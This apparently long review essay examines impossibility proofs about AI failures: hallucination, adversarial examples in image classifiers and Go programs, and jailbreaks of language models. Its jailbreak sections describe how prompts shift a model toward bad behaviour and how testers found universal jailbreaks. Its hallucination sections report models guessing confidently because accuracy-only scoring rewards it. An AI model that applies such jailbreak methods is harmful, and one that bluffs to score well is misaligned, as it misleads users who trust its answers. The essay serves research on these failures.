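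In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examines how the field came to treat the matter as settled. Many people took the proofs to show that neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes this "official interpretation" to the rise of symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules and was then establishing its own funding, authority and legitimacy. Specialists interpreted the proofs in more varied ways. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the field rewrote its official history.

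Some researchers kept working on neural networks throughout the 1970s, so the story that one book killed them is also too simple. Papert complained, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that the standard history had given him a role in a fairy tale about two sister sciences. Researchers also had a respectable reason for pessimism apart from the theorems, because attempts to train networks with several layers had not got far. This is Yudkowsky's weaker kind of "impossible", where nobody can see a way. Olazaran's account helps explain how this weaker claim came to be treated as proved, but it is hard to say how much sooner backpropagation would have caught on if it hadn't been.

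### A truth chosen to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim about hallucination. It treats a language model as any computable function from text to text, and the truth as another computable function that assigns one correct answer to each question. The model learns about the truth only from questions paired with their answers. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it still answers at least one question incorrectly.

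Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They list every model at every stage of its training, and every question. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. A second version of the proof makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

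In this argument, the models are fixed first, and the truth is then chosen to contradict them. It follows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but not that any model is wrong about the capital of France in this one. Xu and colleagues answer that their formal world is part of the real one, and they name real tasks that are too hard for existing models. One is to list every string of *n* characters that can be made from two given letters. For *n* = 100, the list has more than 10³⁰ entries, so a model can't write it out, but most people would call that failure a hallucination only if the model presented an incomplete list as complete.

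The class is also extremely wide, containing every computer program that always gives an answer, and people too if what a brain does is computable. The failure described by the proof therefore belongs to the widest level, every agent with limited knowledge. The proof gives no estimate of how often real models err. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the inevitability but disputes its practical importance.

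Xu and colleagues themselves describe two ways to avoid hallucination. Their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge such as a database, and a model does not hallucinate if it never answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes the second point more precise. When a model may abstain, the impossibility becomes a trade-off between avoiding hallucination and answering more questions.

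Accounts of the result often omit these qualifications. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the result as an innate limitation rooted in computability. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, calls hallucination inherent in current architectures and "not a fixable bug". But Xu and colleagues' proof does not depend on the architecture, so changing the architecture would not help.

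### Facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains a more informative proof, because it gives a rate. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so that nobody could work out a missing one from the others. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in the text. Training on next-word prediction aims for this.

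In this first version, the model produces statements without being asked anything. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines truth only by the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

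Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. If any one of those 20 million were removed, the rest of the text would not contain that birthday. So if users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20 per cent of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. A model that always answers has to guess the unseen birthdays, and will be right once in 365 times. Even if it remembers every birthday it has seen, its error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent.

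The theorem turns this into a guaranteed minimum that holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* = 0.2 and *N* = 100 million, the minimum is 18 per cent minus *δ*.

For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, *s* is close to zero and the theorem does not imply that a model must make errors. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, since it follows rules that a model can learn. They say the same of the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in several places. Language models were notorious for inventing such references, but the proof does not show that this is unavoidable, and a better model or a database of titles might prevent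 it.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit that resembles Minsky and Papert's, because it depends on how much of the input a model can use. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from only the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so it will be wrong half the time on average, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

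### Why a model that may abstain escapes

According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text and had no further training. As a counterexample to the general claim, they describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up in a table or work out with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

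The birthday model can do the same by giving the birthdays it has seen and abstaining on the rest, which brings its error rate to zero. This is consistent with the theorem because abstaining increases *δ*. Call an answer high-probability if the model assigns it a probability above 1/364. *δ* is the difference between the share of such answers in the model's output and their share in the training text. If the text contains no "I don't know" answers, high-probability answers make up all of the abstaining model's output but only 80 per cent of the text. So *δ* is 0.2, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below zero. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates gives each a probability below 1/364, so its *δ* is zero and the full bound applies.

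The abstaining model no longer predicts text faithfully, but it loses only the lucky guesses, which would have answered about one question in 1,800. Hallucination about unseen facts is therefore inherent to calibrated predictors of text but not to language models in general. This conclusion assumes that the model can tell which facts it has seen, and the theorem doesn't establish that it can. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

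### Paying models not to guess

Further training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess so much because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, only one gave any credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no such credit in four others. Developers who select models by these scores are using a proxy that favours guessing over admitting uncertainty.

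If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing is better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50 per cent confidence for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. For an unseen birthday, abstaining is better if the penalty is above 1/364 of a point.

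*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on 63.2 per cent. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −56.2 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. Any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead, though at a penalty of 1 a program that always abstained would beat both.

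When they then told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers would not be penalised, it abstained on only 1.5 per cent of the questions and got 76.7 per cent wrong. Its knowledge had not changed, so most of its earlier advantage in avoiding errors came from abstaining.

In February 2026 the same researchers tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply these results, in per cent of questions:

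| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with remedy | Wrong with remedy | Abstained with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The remedy cut errors by a third to two thirds, but every model also gave fewer correct answers. A developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to reject it.

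Newer models differ widely in how often they bluff. The AA-Omniscience test, from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often, on the questions a model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives June rates of 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 48 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 28 per cent for GLM-5.2. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reports that in November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2 per cent, the lowest of any model that got at least 45 per cent of the questions right. If the updated test defines the rate in the same way, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3 per cent of all the questions. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have to bluff. GPT-5.5's rate shows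 that newer models do not automatically stop bluffing, even at the company where most of this research took place.

Hallucinations still do damage outside tests. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. These are counts, not rates, and lawyers' use of AI probably grew over the same period.

### Replies to the incentive explanation

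*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model has no mechanism for withholding output and must always generate a continuation, so incentives can change only the style of what it generates. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the SimpleQA questions. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a way to encourage abstention by stating the incentives to a model, without retraining it.

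A better objection is that a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. They were badly overconfident, and it is unclear how far better scoring rules would correct this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them by experiment. The later test of GPT-5-mini with and without a stated scoring rule partly separates them, but for only one model.

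### Questions to put to an impossibility proof

Researchers have also published impossibility proofs about jailbreaks and about rewards, and the same four questions help in judging any of them.

A proof that a failure is unavoidable applies only to the class of systems it covers. If that class is narrow, as with trigram models, another design may avoid the failure. If it is so wide that it includes people, the proof is no reason to give the job to a person instead.

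*Which assumptions does it make?* Real systems may already violate one of them. Calibration is an example, because the training that turns a base model into a chatbot often makes the model less calibrated.

*How large a failure does the proof guarantee?* Some proofs establish only that an error exists. Others give a minimum error rate, but it may be much lower than the rate one should expect. In the birthday example, reducing the training examples from 100 million to 1 million lowers the guaranteed minimum from 18 to 8 per cent, although a model that always answers would still get about 20 per cent wrong.

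Both proofs leave open a way to avoid the failure they describe. Language models can already avoid hallucinating by abstaining, though they then withhold some correct answers. Adding layers overcomes the limits of perceptrons. This was known in theory in 1943, but it was of little practical use until people could train the extra layers some four decades later.

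## Adversarial examples in image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers have been trying to eliminate adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013, a longer record of attempted fixes than for any other safety failure in modern machine learning. The results are fairly easy to compare because many of the attempts used the same images and the same limit on how much an attacker may change an image.

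### A worst case close to an ordinary image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make every network they studied misclassify every image they tried, with changes too slight for people to notice. In one set of these adversarial examples, the network classified all the altered photographs as ostriches.

Adversarial changes almost never arise by chance. One small network for reading handwritten digits misread every training image after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors, so anyone who tested the network only with noise would have thought it very reliable.

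Networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on entirely separate images, also misclassified some of the altered digits. The share that carried over from one network to another ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* that makes a classifier *f* give a chosen wrong label *l* to an image *x*:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

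Later work mostly fixes the distance in advance and asks whether any change within it does harm. If *y* is the correct label, the classifier is robust at *x* when

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* with all |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and each number can usually be changed by at most 8. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change within that limit. Nobody can try every change, so testers use the strongest methods they have to search for changes that cause errors, and the robust accuracy they report is an upper limit that a better search may lower.

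### Why small changes have large effects

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause was instead that networks behave too linearly, much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a sum has 3,072 inputs with weights of size *w*, and each input shifts by *ε* in whichever direction does harm. The total moves by 3,072*wε*. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by only √3,072 *wε*, or about 55*wε*. This would explain why random noise is harmless and, if different networks learn similar weights, why examples that fool one network also fool others. It suggests that a less linear architecture might avoid the problem.

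In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data and in what training rewards. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *g* is useful if *y* · *g*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each image. Some useful features are fragile. They help classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can make them indicate the wrong class.

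To show that such features exist, they altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, choosing the false classes at random, so that the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images got 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harsher version, every dog might become a cat and every cat a ship, so the visible clues consistently pointed to a wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7 per cent right. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like, in a form people do not see.

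If this is correct, a new architecture will not help much, because, as with the tank detector, training for accuracy does not favor a dog's ears over an invisible pattern. The fix is to stop networks from using fragile features, which would probably make them somewhat less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that contained mainly the features a robust network relied on, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. They also describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though ordinary training does not find it, so robustness does not necessarily require a loss of accuracy.

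Fragile features probably do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of parameters and involve no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that such bugs might exist.

More recent work traces the flaw to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by making them share units. Each feature corresponds to a direction **v** in the space of the units' outputs, and the directions overlap. When the network reads off feature *j*, it gets

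*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)

where *a*ⱼ is the feature's true strength and the sum is interference from all the others. An ordinary image contains few features at once, so the interference stays small. A worst-case change can turn on many features slightly, and their interference adds up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to represent 100 features with 20 units and found that the more the features shared units, the more vulnerable the networks were to attack. Training the networks to resist attack reduced the sharing. They found signs of the same effect in a full-sized image network, but could not alter the sharing there directly to test whether robustness would change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between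 features to predict closely which input changes would cause errors in small networks. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of these changes that also worked on another network rose from 5 to 98 per cent. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause the vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

Sharing units lets a small network do the work of a much larger one, so Gorton and Lewis infer that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network of a given size can become robust only by giving up some capacity. The flaw would then be inherent to networks that pack their features tightly, though developers could in principle make up for the lost capacity with bigger networks.

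These accounts may all be partly right, but they place the flaw at different levels. The record of defences helps somewhat in choosing between them.

### Nine defences and one that lasted

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports adaptive tests of nine defences from a leading conference that year. In an adaptive test, the tester knows the defence and searches for failures that survive it. All nine defences supposedly held even against someone with full access to the network. Seven made harmful changes to images hard to find with the usual search methods but did not eliminate them. Better searches broke six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy on altered images to 9 per cent or less, and the other partly.

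The six defences had hidden the vulnerability to adversarial examples without fixing it. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence of an inherent flaw than it seems, and mostly shows that people had been testing defences badly.

The other two defences used *adversarial training*. The computer searches for the worst allowed change to each training image, and then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly. In symbols, it looks for parameters *θ* that achieve

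min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *L* measures how wrong the answer is. The stronger of the two kept 47 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the usual limit. The other kept 15 per cent at half that distance.

Adversarial training has improved considerably since then, reaching 71 per cent in 2023. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) put the best model at 75.28 per cent. The newest CIFAR-10 models in that comparison date from 2024, so progress has slowed, perhaps partly because fewer people are trying.

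The same model gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered images right and the best undefended model gets 99.5 per cent, so the defended model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Much of the difference comes from its older type of architecture, which scores about 95 or 96 per cent without a defence. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture, and found only two defended models that did better on unaltered images, each by about 0.4 points. One would expect such a consistent loss of accuracy if networks were giving up fragile but useful features, or sharing units less. It fits less well with the idea that the architecture is too linear.

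A certified defence provides a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the network's answer for a given image. Gorton and Lewis mention two approaches. Verification calculates limits on the network's output across all allowed changes. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer, which gives a guarantee that holds with very high probability. A cleverer attack cannot overturn these results, so not every answer of every network can be altered by imperceptible changes. But a certificate covers only small changes of the kind it specifies, so it does not protect against an attacker who makes a larger change or rotates the image.

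### A ceiling near 90 per cent

Perhaps adversarial training just needs more computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this by training networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, the curve they fitted to the results has the form

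*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow, but *E* stays. Using the curve to choose better combinations of *N* and *D*, they reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, a record at the time.

The curve also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same figure, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would occupy 25,000 of the best chips then available for some 3,000 years, and is about a hundred million times the computation used in all their experiments. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, and it assumes that methods don't change, but it makes it unlikely that scale alone will solve the problem. They also take the difficulty of defending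 such tiny pictures as a bad sign for large language models.

Much of the residual 10 per cent error seems to come from the benchmark. The study's best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the research team classified those 2,629 images themselves and were right about 64 per cent of the time. Assuming they would have got all the other images right, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

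With help from the language model GPT-4, which also classified the images, the team judged that 727 of the 2,629 no longer matched their labels. Some had become a blur. In 39 per cent of the 727, the alteration had turned the image into a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. It makes little sense to count those cases as failures of machine vision. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent, and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

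Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the comparison favours them because the changes came from a search for those that would most mislead the network, with no such search for each person. Bartoldson and colleagues cite other experiments in which small alterations did fool people, especially alterations designed against networks that had already been made robust. As networks become harder to fool, their remaining mistakes therefore seem to become more like ours. However, the benchmark's defects account for only about 28 per cent of the model's errors, and people could usually still see the right answer in the other 1,902 images.

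### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

CIFAR-10 classifiers are small, and a much more capable system might be robust without special effort. The board game Go is a good place to test this, because programs have played it far better than any person for years. It also avoids two complications of the image benchmark. The rules determine who lost, so there are no invalid examples, and the aim is already to play well against every opponent, so robustness need not come at the expense of ordinary skill.

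Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses a move by combining a neural network's evaluation of positions and moves with a search through possible continuations. The opponents won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent even when it examined 10 million positions before each move. They are otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs.

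KataGo loses these games because it fails to detect when a large, ring-shaped group of its stones is about to be captured. Other superhuman programs have the same weakness, and human experts have learned to beat several of them this way without a computer's help. An earlier opponent had beaten KataGo, when it played without search, by getting it to end the game too soon. After Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule against that mistake, the next opponent won no games that way but exploited the ring weakness.

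Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was adding ring positions to KataGo's training, which its developer had been doing since December 2022. For the second, they put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against them. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, an architecture quite different from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They then trained opponents to beat each defended program. The table combines their results with one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by their research institute, FAR.AI.

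| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program and opponent | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

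The defences stopped KataGo from losing to the original opponent and generally made it harder for new ones to beat, especially when it searched more. One new opponent won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, the program needs fewer than 512 positions per move for superhuman play, and training that opponent took less than 5 per cent of the computation that had gone into the program. Another opponent exposed an entirely different weakness in the December 2023 version, which gave away two stones for no reason.

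Great skill at Go did not make these programs robust. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional architecture cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which the programs learn by playing against themselves. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare in such games but come in enormously many varieties, and that what the program learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them well enough. An opponent needs to find only one variety that the program misjudges.

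People can easily explain to a novice how to defend a ring, so the failure does not extend to every agent with limited knowledge. This is a reason to think another way of learning Go would avoid it. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against an already known attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks could let a program train against many more. They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have produced strong play in poker and the board game Stratego. They expect a robust Go program to need significant design changes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed KataGo's exploitable weaknesses among the known flaws of self-taught programs.

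## Jailbreaks of language models

Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, but they have no equivalent of the limit on how far each pixel may change. Users can write whatever they like, so developers have to defend against every text that fits in the model's input. Their first defence was safety training, and several have since added filters outside the model. Two mathematical results suggest that safety training alone cannot eliminate jailbreaks, but they apply much less well to filters.

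### Why the forbidden ability survives

Safety training mainly changes how a model responds to requests, and leaves in place the dangerous knowledge it learned earlier. This is partly because developers want to keep the model helpful, so they limit how far safety training can move it from an earlier version.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, explain how this limit preserves harmful answers. The usual form of training by reward maximises

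average reward − *k* × (distance from the earlier version)

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and *k* sets how much that counts. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(reward/*k*). If a harmful answer earns 10*k* less than a refusal, training makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal. That is a large reduction, but any answer that was possible before is still possible.

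As a partial remedy, Su and colleagues changed the comparison for harmful requests, using the answers the earlier version gave when a reminder about ethical standards preceded the request. The average attack success rate fell from 42 to 37 per cent on one set of tests and from 28 to 21 per cent on another, with little loss of helpfulness. They tested a small open model from before 2025, so these rates do not show how current products would perform. The modest gain suggests that the limit on the model's distance from its earlier version is only part of the problem.

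*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks also occur because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. The original training text covers a large part of what people have written, while the set of example refusals is tiny by comparison. A model may therefore understand a request that looks unlike anything it learned to refuse, and its training to follow instructions can then outweigh its training to refuse.

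### A model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability that a model produces a given text as

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P*₊ is a well-behaved part of the model, *P*₋ is a badly behaved part, and *α* is the weight of the bad part before the user types anything. A model can always be split this way, for instance by grouping the sources of its training text. Every sentence gets a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The bad part's average score must stay at or below some negative number *γ* for every prompt.

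The crucial condition is that one can tell the two parts apart. Take a passage of any length from the bad part, and compare the probabilities that the two parts give to its next sentence. There must be a fixed *β* above zero such that, on average,

ln [*P*₋(next sentence) / *P*₊(next sentence)] > *β*

The text of a prompt is then evidence about which part is producing it. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds that the bad part is producing the text by at least about *e*^*β*, making the model more likely to continue as that part would. If the two parts were indistinguishable, no prompt could change these odds.

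Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

(1/*β*) × [ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4]

sentences brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, which makes it almost as bad as the bad part alone.

If *β* is 5, *ε* is 0.01 and *α* is one in a million, the formula gives 4.0 sentences. If better safety training then cuts *α* a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the bad part has a thousandth of its former weight when nobody is trying to bring it out, but an attacker still needs only 5.3 sentences. Each thousandfold cut adds (ln 1,000)/*β*, or about 6.9/*β*, sentences, which is about a third of a sentence when *β* is 20.

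Some other defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the model writes *m* answers and the user sees only the best one, the required length grows by (ln *m*)/*β*, so choosing from 1,000 answers achieves as much as the thousandfold cut. Putting good instructions before the user's text increases the required length by an amount roughly proportional to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more.

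Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, using traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They put *β* between 5 and 20, and *α* between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. In one experiment, their estimates implied that about three sentences would turn the model's behaviour bad, and it did turn bad at around that length. Since nobody can extract the true bad part of a model, they substituted a copy trained to behave badly.

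They also found that *β* was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in one without safety training. They conjecture from this that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out deliberately.

The theorem guarantees only that the model's next sentence will be bad. Developers worry most about the model giving several pages of correct technical instructions, which would be a much larger failure than one hostile sentence. Wolf and colleagues think the argument would extend to longer passages, but with different values of *α* and *β*.

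### Counting the harmful answers

Su and colleagues divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to bake a cake, and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. For each harmful concept there are *n* possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model gives each a probability. A jailbreak succeeds if the combined probability of the harmful answers reaches a small threshold *p*.

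They assume that new wording can move the model's probabilities by a distance of up to *d*. For a model picked at random from those that training might produce, the attacker's chance of success is then at least

1 − *G* × [1 − Φ(*a* + *d*√(*n* − 1))]

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which approaches 1 as the number in its brackets grows. The quantity *a* rises with the share of possible answers that are harmful. *G* is the highest density of trained models, relative to an even spread over all possible models, in the region of models that the attacker cannot push into harmful behaviour.

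Su and colleagues argue that *a* is large in practice, because the possible harmful answers far outnumber the safe answers that developers have time to write. But the result also depends heavily on *G*. If the number inside Φ's brackets is 4, the expression in square brackets is about 0.00003. If *G* is then 1,000, the attacker's chance is at least 97 per cent. If *G* is 100,000, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

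Su and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails if the models are concentrated in an extremely safe area. Safety training is meant to concentrate them there, and so to make *G* large. The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is therefore too strong unless someone shows that real training doesn't achieve this concentration.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is more informative about prompts, because it derives a prompt's effect from the difference between the two parts, whereas Su and colleagues assume how far an attacker can move the model. But both proofs rely on the premise that safety training leaves some harmful behaviour in place. The limit on distance is a good reason to believe this about current training methods, though not about every possible one.

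### Filters, bans and missing knowledge

Both proofs are about a single model with fixed parameters, whereas a filter is a separate program that reads the exchange and can block an answer. Wolf and colleagues come closest to covering filters when they consider choosing the best of *m* answers, but that procedure always shows the user an answer, while a filter can block all of them. Most such filters are trained networks that make mistakes of their own, so some text may well get past both the model and the filter. Neither theorem proves that such text exists or establishes how long it would have to be.

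Jailbreaks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model normally got 74 per cent of the questions right on a hard science test, but got 49 and 32 per cent under two jailbreaks of a kind that had evaded earlier filters. The researchers warn that the large difference between the two jailbreaks means attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

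The proofs also leave out account bans, because neither theorem includes a penalty for failed attempts. In Su and colleagues' framework, an attacker whose prompt barely reaches the threshold *p* needs about 1/*p* tries to get one harmful answer. If *p* is 0.01 and the developer closes an account after ten tries, the attacker will need about ten accounts. But bans depend on detection, so they do little against a jailbreak that works reliably and looks harmless.

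The proofs also do not cover a model that never learned the dangerous material. A jailbreak might get it to answer, but the answer would be useless. Developers can try to produce such a model by removing harmful documents from the training text. This is hard because a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

The proofs therefore apply only to models that keep a dangerous ability after safety training and have no other safeguard between them and the user. Products with good filters are outside that class, so only tests can show how well they resist jailbreaks.

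### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of leading models in cooperation with their developers. Its testers act as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they had found one in every system tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

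The effort required had increased a great deal, however. The Institute compared how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first model took 10 minutes, because the expert could still exploit a publicly known weakness, and the jailbreak succeeded on 98 per cent of requests. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, which succeeded on 89 per cent. The often-quoted 40-fold increase comes from this comparison.

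The comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute's experts also jailbroke the first model so quickly because of a single leftover weakness, so the ratio is little evidence of how fast safeguards improve in general. On the other hand, the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also measured whether the models complied, which does not establish that a novice could use the answers.

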